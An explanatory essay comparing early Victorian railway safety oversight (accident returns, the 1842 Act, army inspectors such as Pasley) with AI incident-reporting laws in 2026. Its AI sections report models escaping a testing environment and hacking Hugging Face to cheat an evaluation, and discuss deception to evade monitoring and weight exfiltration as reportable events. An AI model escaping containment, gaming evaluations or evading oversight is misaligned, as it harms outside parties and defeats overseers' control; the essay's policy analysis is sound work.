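# Railway safety oversight during Britain's 1840s investment boom, and its lessons for AI

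## Britain's railways and the investment boom of the 1840s

The Railway Mania was a boom in British railway shares and new railway projects that lasted from about 1843 to 1847. Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, and building went on for years after they fell. Private investors paid for practically all of it. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) estimates that investors put about £44 million into railways in 1847, the year of heaviest spending, when the whole national budget was about £50 million.

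Britain already had a railway safety office when the boom began. Parliament had provided for it in 1840, when railway share prices were low and few people expected many more main lines. The office, called the Railway Department, was part of the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for commerce. Parliament had designed this oversight for a much smaller industry than the one the boom financed.

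The industry was young. The Liverpool and Manchester, the first modern passenger line, opened in 1830. Railways carried about 5.5 million passengers in 1838 and 30 million in 1845, according to The Peel Web's *The Growth and Impact of Railways*.

### From prospectus to opening day

A railway began with a group of promoters who formed a provisional committee, chose a route with an engineer's help and advertised for shareholders in the newspapers. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) describes how successful applicants then paid a deposit of 10 per cent and received scrip, a certificate that entitled whoever held it to shares if the company came into legal existence. The law did not allow trade in scrip, but people bought and sold it freely. The original subscribers remained liable without limit for all the company's debts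 until it legally existed.

The promoters also needed a private Act of Parliament for each line, which gave one company the power to build it, because only an Act could force landowners to sell. For the session that opened early the next year, promoters had to file their plans by 30 November, along with a subscription contract in which people who had paid their deposits bound themselves to provide three-quarters of the capital. A committee of five MPs then heard the case for the railway and the objections of landowners and rival companies. Each MP had to declare that neither they nor their constituents had an interest in the line.

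Once a railway company had its Act, it bought land, hired contractors and began asking shareholders for the rest of their money in instalments, known as calls. Until the calls were complete, the shares were only part-paid, which *Bubbles and Leverage* (Campbell, 2010) shows magnified both gains and losses. Suppose a buyer had paid £2 towards a £20 share. If the market value of a fully paid share rose to £22, the part-paid share would be worth £4, because its holder still owed £18. A rise of one-tenth in the value of the fully paid share would therefore double the buyer's money, and a fall of one-tenth would wipe it out. People who subscribed to new railways in 1845 and sold on the first day of trading made an average gain of 107 per cent beyond the market's movement. At the peak, the stock market listed almost two hundred new railways, but their combined deposits would have paid in full for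 fewer than twenty.

Under a general Act of 1845, if a shareholder missed a call, after two months the company could sue for the money or declare the share forfeit. It had to confirm a forfeiture at a general meeting at least two months later before it could sell the share. Companies were already forfeiting shares before the Act. Campbell cites the Cheltenham and Great Western, where nearly a quarter of the 7,500 shares issued had been forfeited by 1843.

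The best breakdown of construction spending comes from Captain Douglas Galton's *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade* (1859), the Railway Department's review of the year 1858. On average, about 66 per cent went on works, 18 per cent on land and compensation, 10 per cent on engines and carriages, and 6 per cent on lawyers and Parliament.

Through most of this sequence, nobody outside the company had the job of checking whether the line would be safe. The parliamentary committee dealt mainly with property and competition, and an Act could itself require a bad design. In Hansard's *House Of Commons* report for 23 July 1840, one member complained about the junction between the Greenwich and Croydon lines, where the builders had followed a mistake in the Act. Another member said that the directors, guided by their engineers, were then responsible for opening a line,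 and that a court would make them pay damages if they opened it too soon and people got hurt.

The Act of 1840 required a company to give the Board of Trade a month's notice before opening a line, and allowed the Board to send an inspecting officer, an army engineer, to examine it. From 1842 the Board could also postpone the opening. The company and its engineer remained in charge of design, construction and the daily running of trains, although the Board sent an officer to investigate serious accidents.

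### The first boom and the Act of 1840

Investors had already been through a smaller railway boom. According to Thorpe's *Parliamentary papers and Railway Mania*, Parliament authorised 59 railways in 1836 and 1837, with more than 1,500 miles of route and about £35 million of capital. Subscribers then had to pay a deposit of only 2 per cent, and a select committee questioned one man who had signed for £1,500 with no apparent means of paying it. Share prices collapsed in the late 1830s. Most of the lines still went ahead, well over budget, and by 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, ten times as much as in 1833.

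In the early 1840s, Britain's railway building seemed to be nearly over. Odlyzko quotes the president of the Institution of Civil Engineers advising young engineers at the time to prepare for work abroad, and *The Economist* remarking in September 1843 that England had already built most of its great lines.

Parliament took up railway safety during this lull, with a select committee in 1839 and a Bill in 1840. Until then each company had been governed by its own private Act and very little general law. In the July debate John Easthope, an opponent, argued that the companies' interests and the public's were the same and that members knew too little to legislate. Sir James Graham, a supporter, believed that companies had opened nearly every railway before it was ready, and pointed to a viaduct on the Preston and Lancaster line that had recently given way and, by luck, killed no one. Other supporters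 argued that Parliament had given the companies power over other people's land and, in practice, a monopoly, so it had a duty to watch how they used both. The clause requiring companies to give notice before opening a railway passed by 84 votes to 18.

Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* became law on 10 August, with public safety as its stated purpose. Nine days later a train left the rails on the Brentwood incline in Essex, allegedly at excessive speed, and four people died, according to *Details of the Fatal Accident*. The department's return, which The Victorian Web (2018) reproduces, lists 28 accidents in the last five months of 1840, with 22 deaths and 131 cases of injury. All of 1841 had 29 accidents and 24 deaths. The 1840 figures start in August because the new Act gave the department the power to demand them, so they don't show whether the year was unusually dangerous. Most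 of the accidents associated with 1840 came after the Act, and the great boom came three years after that.

The department changed form during the boom. The National Archives' *Board of Trade* catalogue explains that it began as an attachment to the Board of Trade's statistical office and soon became a separate unit. In 1844 the government reorganised it as a Railway Board. An independent body of Railway Commissioners took over its work from 1846 to 1851, when the work returned to the Board of Trade.

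### Rising dividends, then calls

The boom had ordinary causes at first. Harvests were good from 1842 to 1844, interest rates were low and the railways were doing well. Between 1843 and 1846, the ten largest companies increased passenger receipts by 41 per cent and goods receipts by 42 per cent, while adding only 25 per cent to their mileage. These figures come from parliamentary papers, cited in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012). Dividends rose, and share prices rose ahead of them.

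As share prices rose, promoters proposed more railways. Parliament passed 37 railway Acts in 1844, authorising companies to raise £18 million in shares and loans, and 118 Acts in 1845, authorising £60.5 million. Campbell and Turner put the peak of railway shares at 8 August 1845, when their index stood at 1,984. It stayed close to that level for two months. Then news arrived of the potato blight and a poor harvest, the Bank of England raised its discount rate from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent, and investors began to realise how many lines were planned. By the end of November the index had fallen 18 per cent.

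Promoters had not slowed down, and by the deadline of 30 November 1845 Parliament had received 562 applications by Campbell and Turner's count, or about 800 by Odlyzko's. On 23 April 1846 the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, told the Commons that 519 railway Bills were pending and would together authorise another £304 million (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*). Peel did not expect Parliament to pass them all. But many subscribers wanted to get out, and the law seemed to require every scripholder to agree before a company without an Act could dissolve. Peel proposed a way for them to reconsider. Parliament still passed 270 railway Acts that year and authorised £132.6 million, more than twice the 1845 figure, although share prices were already well below their peak.

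From this point, the damage came from calls, the companies' demands for further payment on partly paid shares. Peel gave the example of an investor who bought a Caledonian Railway share in 1845 at a premium of £12. With £10 paid up on the share by the following April, the investor had spent £22 on something that would fetch £6 14s when Peel spoke. Campbell finds that share prices fell substantially in the weeks when companies made calls. The payments were also large relative to the national economy. Railway investment rose from 5.7 per cent of gross domestic product in 1846 to 6.7 per cent in 1847, and was still 4.7 per cent in 1848. A parliamentary committee counted this investment among the causes of the financial crisis of 1847.

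In October 1848 several leading companies announced that they would drop much of their planned construction. The next year, dividends were cut and false accounts were exposed at companies under George Hudson, the best-known railway chairman of the time. The index reached its low of 673, about a third of its peak, in April 1850. Charlotte Brontë, whose letters Odlyzko quotes, owned shares in one of Hudson's companies, the York and North Midland. The shares originally cost £50, rose to £120, and had fallen to £20 by late 1849.

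### Miles authorised and miles opened

The timing of railway openings was quite different from the timing of Parliament's approvals. Galton's report gives both, along with what had become of each year's approvals by the end of 1858.

| Year | Miles authorised in the year | Miles opened in the year | Of the miles authorised that year, open by end of 1858 | Of the miles authorised that year, formally abandoned by end of 1858 |
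|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 204 | 792 | 0 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 296 | 2,389 | 56 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 606 | 2,214 | 1,065 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 803 | 317 | 439 |
| 1848 | 371 | 1,182 | 64 | 27 |
| 1849 | 16 | 869 | 3 | 0 |

Railway authorisations peaked in 1846 and openings in 1848, about three years after share prices peaked. Of the 1,182 miles that opened in 1848, Parliament had authorised 604 in 1845 and 403 in 1846. On 1 May 1848, 188,177 people were building railways, over three times as many as worked on the lines already open. Two years later, fewer than 59,000 people were building them.

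Safety inspectors have nothing to inspect until a line is nearly finished, so inspection work lags behind investment. The mileage due for inspection in 1848 was almost six times that of 1844. The Railway Commissioners had to inspect it when many companies were short of cash and their shareholders were complaining about calls for further payments on their shares.

Inspectors never examined a good deal of the authorised network because companies never built it. By 1858, nearly all the mileage Parliament had approved in 1844 was open, but less than half of the 1846 mileage was, and under a quarter of the 1847 mileage. Across all years, companies had formally given up 1,610 miles through later Acts or official warrants, and had let their powers to buy land and finish the works run out on another 2,473 miles. Together these made up about a quarter of all the mileage Parliament had authorised up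 to then. Anyone who estimated the inspectors' future workload from the Acts of 1846 would have badly overestimated it and expected it too early.

### Why investors paid for it

Odlyzko argues that investors could have known better, and calls the episode a "collective hallucination". His main argument compares the railways' actual revenue with the revenue investors were counting on. British railways took in about £6 million in 1845. To deliver the returns investors hoped for, the network they had in mind would have needed roughly £60 million a year by 1850 or 1852, over a tenth of national income. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Published forecasts by "traffic takers", who counted existing traffic on roads and canals, also projected profits of only about 7 per cent of capital for the new lines, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in the 1830s. That left little room for error, but construction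 cost about 50 per cent more than planned and revenue was 30 to 40 per cent below forecast.

Odlyzko blames the earlier boom for investors' failure to calculate whether the new railways would have enough traffic. Shareholders who had held on through the slump after that boom had seen their lines eventually do well, so they took falling share prices in 1846 to be a temporary effect of calls for further payments on their shares. *The Times* and other critics kept asking where the money to build the railways would come from, but hardly anyone questioned the traffic.

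Campbell thinks investors were short-sighted but sensible given what they expected. The evidence is 417 regressions, one for each week from 1843 to 1850, comparing railway companies with 22 large companies in other industries. Each relates a company's dividend yield to its risk and to the growth in dividends that followed. When future growth is left out, railway shares look too expensive in 80 of the weeks. Including the next two years of growth removes the overpricing for the whole of the boom, but including six years brings it back for 41 weeks. Investors had therefore judged near-term dividend growth correctly but failed to foresee what came later. Dividends kept rising until 1847, after which a recession and poor returns on the new lines reduced them. In 1849 the York and North Midland was earning 7 per cent on the lines that Parliament had approved before the Mania. Its lines from the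 1845 session returned only 0.6 per cent, and its 1846 lines returned almost nothing, under 0.1 per cent.

The investors were not mostly beginners. Campbell and Turner examined the subscriber lists printed by Parliament and found that women and clergymen, the supposedly naive investors, provided 1.2 per cent of the capital, while merchants provided 30.7 per cent. This counts against the popular view that the public was swindled, but it does little to settle the argument with Odlyzko, who never claimed that only novices were fooled and names Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill among those who invested.

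Odlyzko and Campbell disagree over whether the information available at the time was enough to show that the lines could not be profitable, but their accounts are less opposed than they look. Odlyzko says investors could have been certain by mid-1846, and admits that the case for mid-1845, when prices peaked, is weaker. Campbell's regressions cover established companies that were already paying dividends, and they test whether railway shares were expensive compared with other shares, not whether the country needed another 4,538 miles of track. Campbell probably better explains why shares rose, and Odlyzko why the projects of 1846 went ahead. By then, many shareholders were paying because their contracts required it, whatever they now believed.

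### Frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that are expensive to build and run and use a great deal of electricity. Investors are paying for much of this before anyone knows what it will earn, as railway shareholders paid for viaducts and stations in the 1840s, and the amounts are now large enough to compare with that boom. The companies' own engineers also make most of the decisions that safety depends on, while the public bodies that oversee them are new and small. More investment gives those bodies more models to examine, and makes any delay they might ask for more expensive for the company.

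## Accident reports that companies had to send to the government

Most of what the Railway Department knew about accidents came from the companies that had them. In 1840 Parliament gave the Board of Trade the right to ask for accident figures, and in 1842 it also required companies to report the worst accidents without being asked.

### From returns on request to notice within 48 hours

Under section 3 of the 1840 Act, the Board could order every railway company to fill in the Board's form on traffic, tolls and fares, and on all accidents "attended with personal Injury". A company had 30 days to send it, and owed £20 for each day of wilful neglect after that. The Board had to ask all the companies at the same time, or record in its minutes why it had exempted one. Until the Board asked, a company had no duty under the Act to tell it anything, even about a crash that killed passengers.

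Under Section 4, any company officer who wilfully made a false return committed a misdemeanour, a criminal offence for which the officer was personally liable. The company paid the penalty for a late return.

William Gladstone, then vice-president of the Board of Trade, introduced a second Bill on 8 February 1842. In UK Parliament's record of the debate, he explains that companies had to report only accidents that hurt someone, although "great negligence might be practised, without causing such an injury". If two trains miss each other by luck, the signalling fault that nearly made them collide will still be there the next day. Gladstone therefore wanted directors to report every accident, "whether formidable or not".

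The *Railway Regulation Act 1842*, passed in July, was narrower than that. Section 7 automatically required a company to notify the Board within 48 hours of any accident that caused serious personal injury to "the Public using" the railway. A company that wilfully failed to give notice forfeited £5 a day, a quarter of the 1840 rate.

Section 8 dealt with the accidents that had worried Gladstone. It required a company to send returns of serious accidents, "whether attended with personal Injury or not", but only if the Board ordered them. The company then had 14 days to send them, and again owed £5 for each day it was late.

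Section 8 returns were also privileged, which meant that nobody could use them as evidence in court. If a company admitted to a faulty signal, for example, an injured passenger's lawyer could not cite the admission. The wording does not extend this protection to the 48-hour notices. Because the two Acts counted as one law, the offence of making a false return applied to the new returns too.

### The three classes of accident in 1841

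The department collected the 1841 figures under the weaker power it had from 1840. In a February 1842 report, which The Peel Web's *Railway accidents* reproduces, its officers sorted the 1841 accidents into three classes.

| Class of accident | Accidents | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Injury or danger to the public from causes beyond passengers' control | 29 | 24 | 72 |
| 2. Injury to people through their own negligence or misconduct | 36 | 17 | 20 |
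| 3. Injury to company servants, with no danger to the public | 60 | 28 | 36 |

A *Railway Times* reprint on The Victorian Web has 71 injured in the first class instead of 72.

The officers reported that railways had become much safer since 1840, with fewer collisions in particular, but they compared totals only for the first class of accidents, which made up 29 of the year's 125 accidents and 24 of its 69 deaths. More people died in the third class, and the true number was probably higher. The officers admitted in a note that the figures for company servants were incomplete, because the Board had not asked companies to report accidents "which are not of a public nature".

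The Board could have asked companies to report injuries to workers, because the 1840 Act covered every railway accident that involved personal injury, whether to staff or passengers. In 1842 Parliament wrote the Board's priorities into law by requiring notice within 48 hours only for injuries to the public using the line. Returns under section 8 covered only accidents "in the course of the public Traffic", so neither new duty covered people building a line that had not yet opened. At the height of construction, these workers far outnumbered the staff of the open lines.

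The second class had a different weakness, because it required a judgement that the victim was to blame, and the department depended largely on the company's account. The Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* for 1856 shows the problem more clearly. By then the department was counting passengers, workers and other people separately. Companies reported the deaths of 142 workers, including contractors' workers, which was half of all the deaths on the railways that year. From the companies' reports, the department attributed 112 of these deaths to the workers' own misconduct or lack of caution.

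Twelve of those 112 people died between buffers or under wheels while coupling or uncoupling moving vehicles. Yet the same report describes the usual coupling system as defective and a frequent cause of accidents to workers. It recommends a different design, but says that converting the existing stock would be expensive. Someone who read only the totals would have concluded that railway workers needed to take more care.

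In 1856, inspecting officers investigated 71 accidents themselves and blamed only six solely on negligence by junior staff. Most of the 71 were train accidents, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the one for workers' deaths, but the gap is wide enough to make the companies' explanations look doubtful.

### The luggage trucks near Bridgwater

On 23 June 1845, near the peak of the share boom, the Marquess of Lansdowne asked in the House of Lords whether companies had to report their accidents. The Earl of Dalhousie, president of the Board of Trade, replied that they had to report any fatal accident within 48 hours, and other accidents within a longer time. According to UK Parliament's record of the exchange, he added that to the best of his knowledge such reports were "invariably made", and that the Board would enforce the full penalty if a company failed to make one.

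The Duke of Wellington then asked about luggage trucks that had come off the rails near Bridgwater, in Somerset. Dalhousie answered that the Board had received no report of the accident and did not know about it.

The company probably had not broken the law. Nobody in the exchange mentioned an injury, and if the derailment did not seriously hurt a member of the public, section 7 did not apply. The company would then have had to report it only if the Board had ordered returns of that kind under section 8. Perhaps the Board had a standing order that the company ignored, but Dalhousie did not mention one. More likely, the Board did not know about the accident because the Act did not require the company to report it.

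Dalhousie had also misdescribed the Act. It required companies to report deaths and serious injuries within 48 hours, but only those among the public using the line. They did not have to report anything else, including the death of an engine driver, until the Board asked. This mistake could have discouraged the Board from asking, since a minister who thinks the reports are already complete has little reason to order more. The Board could not have discovered the gap from its own files, which held only the reports that companies had sent.

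Parliament closed most of the gap in 1871. The Regulation of Railways Act of that year, available in the Irish Statute Book, required companies to report any accident that killed or injured anyone, including workers, and any derailment of a passenger train. They had to send notice by the earliest practicable post, or by telegraph if the Board ordered it. They had to report most other types of accident only if the Board had named them in an order. A company therefore didn't have to report goods trucks coming off the rails if nobody was hurt and no order applied.

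### AI incident reporting laws in late 2026

Lawmakers writing rules for AI have had to answer Gladstone's question again, and most have been as cautious as the Parliament of 1842.

California's main law on frontier AI is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds of event that qualify:

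- death or bodily injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or from someone altering or stealing them
- death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

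Only the last can apply when nobody has been harmed. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definition.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk systems, such as those for marking exams or choosing job applicants. However, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

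Separate EU rules already require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines and adds one for serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. The table compares these duties with the railway companies' duty.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty | What the public can see |
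|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway Regulation Act 1842, section 7 | Accidents that seriously injured the public using the line | 48 hours | Board of Trade | £5 a day for wilful omission | What the department put before Parliament |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
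| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yearly report by the office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authorities | Set by each member state | No duty to publish reports |
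| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | European AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No duty to publish reports |

No public figures seem to exist yet on how many reports any of these bodies has received. California's first summary is due in 2027, and New York's reporting duty has not begun. The Railway Department, despite its gaps, had a table of the 1841 accidents ready by February 1842.

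The penalties are mostly modest. SB 53's penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single $1 million penalty would be less than 0.2% of the company's annual revenue. The EU's penalties could be much larger. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the company faces a civil penalty for them, while the 1840 Act made a false return a crime for the officer responsible.

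California's approach to confidentiality is almost the opposite of Britain's in 1842. Developers send reports through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests. Parliament kept section 8 returns out of court, but Dalhousie did not object to showing accident reports to the Lords or putting them in an annual report.

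### An AI hack below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). OpenAI itself disclosed the hack and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (ABC7 San Francisco, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*, 2026).

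Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California nevertheless said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The incident caused no known injury, which rules out most of the law's definition of a reportable incident. The clause on deception comes closest to applying. Breaking out of a test environment arguably gets around the developer's controls, but whether a report was required would also have depended on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and how much the incident revealed about catastrophic risk.

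The Hugging Face hack closely resembles Bridgwater. Something had obviously gone wrong, luck or circumstance had kept the harm small, and the reporting law did not cover it. The drafting history is also similar. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had earlier written SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required companies to report a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted that bill. It would have been more likely to cover the hack, though lawyers could still have argued over whether the risk had increased.

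More incidents followed, and by the end of September *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covered incidents at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The announcement, which argued for a stronger law, did not list the incidents. It recommended wider incident reporting, which is still only a proposal. A Carnegie Endowment report that month, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), also urged California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

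OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, has asked California to go further too. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wants the law to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for events such as breaking into computer systems. One expert suggested that the extra cost would also hold back OpenAI's competitors. Even if so, monitoring would address a weakness in a reporting duty, since companies can report only the incidents they notice.

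Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests a different test of what to report. Before releasing a model, a company would write a structured argument that the model posed no unacceptable risk to national security. After release, it would have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument, whether or not the event had hurt anyone. This comes closer to what Gladstone wanted than SB 53 does. But the proposal covers models already released to the public, and OpenAI's were still in testing. To include those, it would have to cover internal use, which Ortega accepts is possible in principle.

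### Who can see an AI incident

When a passenger train left the rails, the passengers knew, newspapers could report it, and if someone died, a coroner's inquest heard evidence in public. Anyone could compare these accounts with what the company had sent to the Board, as Wellington did in his question about Bridgwater. The known gaps in the railway figures mainly concerned people and events that passengers were less likely to see, such as workers in a goods yard.

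Many AI incidents have no outside witnesses comparable to a railway's passengers. Hugging Face, as an outside victim, could at least have noticed the intrusion. If the models had found what they were looking for on OpenAI's own network, the only evidence might have been in the company's logs. Even the company can miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Unlike those live services, a model still in testing has no customers to complain about it, so the share of incidents that goes unnoticed could well be higher.

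Public databases do part of the job that newspapers did for railways. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, including reports of harm that nearly happened, and the OECD's monitor collects cases from reputable news media. They are useful for checking on harm to users, such as dangerous advice from a chatbot, but little help if a model escapes from a test environment and the company tells nobody. The California Legislature also told the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, but an outsider would be unlikely to know about such an escape. Employees are more likely to know, and SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation if they raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

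Sidhu and colleagues warn that a much broader reporting duty would burden both companies and the authorities that have to read the reports. A railway with a few incidents a week might have managed to report every accident, as Gladstone proposed, but an AI company's monitors can flag far more events than people have time to check.

Section 8 of the 1842 Act offers a way round this, although the Board seems to have used it too little. A regulator could order every frontier developer to report one type of event for a fixed period, such as a model gaining access to a system it was not supposed to reach. The regulator could then keep, change or drop the requirement depending on the reports. It would have to issue the order before anyone knew which company had a problem. Otherwise, like Dalhousie, it would have to wait to hear about an accident from somebody else.

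The privilege in section 8 is harder to copy. After OpenAI's disclosure, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena for more details (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November Bonta sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Another company might decide that it is safer to say nothing unless the law requires disclosure.

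Keeping incident reports out of court would reduce that fear. On the railways, doing so did relatively little harm to injured people, because passengers and staff could still testify about what they had seen. After an AI incident, though, the company's own records may be the only evidence, so a legislature that protects the report should still let courts see the underlying logs.

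## Inspection of new lines before they opened

As well as receiving accident reports, the Board of Trade had its inspecting officers examine new lines before they carried passengers. From 1842, the Board could keep a line closed based on what the officers found.

### Two notices and a written report

The Act of 1840 required a month's notice before opening for goods lines as well as passenger lines. Its clause headed *Board of Trade may appoint Persons to inspect Railways* let the Board's inspectors enter a railway at any reasonable time and examine the line, stations, works, engines and carriages. They had no further powers, so even if an inspector reported that a bridge was half finished, the company could still open the line on the day it had advertised.

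In 1842 the UK Parliament replaced this rule with a longer procedure. The month's notice remained, but only for lines that would carry passengers. The company also had to send a second notice, at least ten days before opening, saying when it thought the line would be "sufficiently completed for the safe conveyance of passengers, and ready for inspection". A company that opened a line without giving these notices forfeited £20 a day.

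An inspecting officer then visited the line. Under section 6 of the Act, the Board could use its new power to postpone an opening only if the officer reported in writing that opening the line would endanger the public using it. The report had to give one of two grounds. The first was "incompleteness of the works or permanent way", the permanent way being the track and the bed it lay on. The second was that the "establishment for working" the railway, meaning the staff and the arrangements for running trains, was insufficient.

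The Board could postpone an opening for up to a month at a time, and each extension required another inspection and another adverse report. An order bound the company only if it came with a copy of the officer's report, so the company always knew what it had to put right.

Once both notices had run out, the company could start running trains unless the Board had ordered it to wait. If the inspectors were too busy to come, the line could legally open without an inspection.

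The penalty for defying an order was also £20 a day, or £7,300 a year. By the end of 1858 British railways had cost an average of £34,243 a mile, according to Galton, and they were taking about £7 a day for each mile open. A three-mile line with average traffic would therefore have taken enough revenue to cover the fine. The officer's written report probably worried directors more, because if they opened a line against his advice and a train then crashed, they would have to explain why they had ignored the warning.

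### Army officers as inspectors

Under the 1840 Act, no one could become an inspector if they had been a director of a railway company, or had held a paid or responsible post in one, within the past year. This must have excluded many of the people in Britain who knew how to build a railway. The Board chose inspectors from the Royal Engineers, the army's engineering corps, whose officers had technical training and did not depend on the companies for a living.

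The inspectors' experience was mostly outside railways. Captain Joshua Coddington, who became an inspector in 1844, had worked on the official survey of Ireland and then spent about seven years in Bermuda, where he took charge of the works defending the naval dockyard. His senior, Major-General Charles Pasley, had founded the Royal Engineers' school at Chatham and was about 60 when he took charge of railway inspection in 1841. Steamindex's *Inspecting Officers (Railways)* gives these details. Critics continued to question whether army officers were suited to the work. By the end of the 1850s, they could point out that the government had hired civilian contractors to build a railway for its own army in the Crimean War.

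The Act barred people who had recently worked for a railway company from becoming inspectors, but it did not stop inspectors from leaving to join one. Companies frequently asked Coddington to manage their lines while he was a government inspector. He later became general manager of the Caledonian Railway, on very good terms and with the job guaranteed for ten years. Nothing suggests that the offers made him lenient, but a company waiting for his verdict could also have been hoping to hire him.

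Coddington was not the only one to leave. In March 1848 Henry Labouchere, president of the Board of Trade, told the Commons that some of the Board's expert advisers, though very well paid, had left for higher salaries at railway companies (Hansard).

### How much new line each inspector had

The department began in 1840 with one inspector and added an assistant in 1844. The Railway Commissioners, who took over the work in 1846, had posts for three. British History Online's *Office-Holders in Modern Britain* (1974) gives these numbers and records that the Commissioners left one post vacant in 1850. The Board had three inspectors again after a reorganisation in 1853. Dividing Galton's mileage by the number of posts gives a rough measure of each inspector's workload.

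| Year | Miles opened | Inspectors' posts | Miles per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 204 | 2 | 102 |
| 1848 | 1,182 | 3 | 394 |
| 1858 | 426 | 3 | 142 |

The number of inspectors grew by only half between 1844 and 1848, so each had nearly four times as much new line to examine. The true increase could have been larger or smaller, because the assistant may not have served for all of 1844 and some of the three posts may have been vacant for part of 1848. The inspectors also investigated accidents.

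Whether 394 miles was too much for one inspector depends on what an inspection involved. Pasley once covered 57 miles in a day, and at that rate an inspector could have covered his share of the 1848 openings in a week. In 1858, inspectors visited a line of about 12 miles in Ireland five times before they were satisfied. At that rate, 394 miles would have taken more than 160 days of visits, without counting travel or writing reports. Inspectors could still visit every new line during the boom, but they had much less time for repeat visits.

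The government knew the work was coming. Later in 1848 Labouchere told the Commons that about 1,200 miles would open by the end of the year (Hansard, *The Railway Commission*), and the actual figure was only 18 miles lower. But the MPs in these debates were mainly concerned with the Commissioners' cost. George Hudson, the railway chairman, thought one man of common sense could do all the work, and Gladstone expected the next three years to be easier than the last ten.

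Gladstone's prediction covered all of the department's business. For inspection alone, it was badly wrong, since more miles opened in each of 1848, 1849 and 1850 than in any year from 1844 to 1846. Sir James Graham more usefully suggested paying engineer officers generously for occasional work and leaving the permanent staff as it was. The army could have lent officers for the two or three busiest years and taken them back afterwards.

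### Pasley and the North British Railway

The inspectors' best-known mistake came before the busiest years. In May 1846, Pasley inspected the North British Railway's 57-mile line from Edinburgh to Berwick, near the English border. He did this within a single day, according to Steamindex's *North British Railway Study Group Journal Number 140-159*, which summarises an article by Donald Cattanach. Pasley found some structures extremely sound and others very poor. He required the company to rebuild two bridges, and the line stayed closed.

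On 17 June Pasley returned, inspected the structures he had criticised and allowed the line to open. It opened the next day, according to the North British Railway Study Group's *A brief history of the NBR*, although Steamindex gives the date as 22 July. If the earlier date is right, the company was ready to open when Pasley arrived, and any new objection would have meant cancelling the opening the day before.

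On 31 July the ground subsided at Markle, east of Edinburgh, and the early morning mail train derailed, bruising the driver and the company's locomotive superintendent. On 28 September torrential rain cut the line in several places and left 19 miles unusable. The company put up temporary works to restore the service. Pasley travelled over them and approved them too, but some then failed.

That November, *The Use of General Pasley*, an article in the weekly magazine *The Spectator*, joked that a company only had to drive the inspector down its line, and "if he is not killed he will be quite satisfied". This was also a serious criticism of Pasley's method, because his safe journey showed only that the line could carry one train, perhaps a lighter one than usual, on one day. It did not test how the embankments would behave in heavy rain, which was what mattered on the North British.

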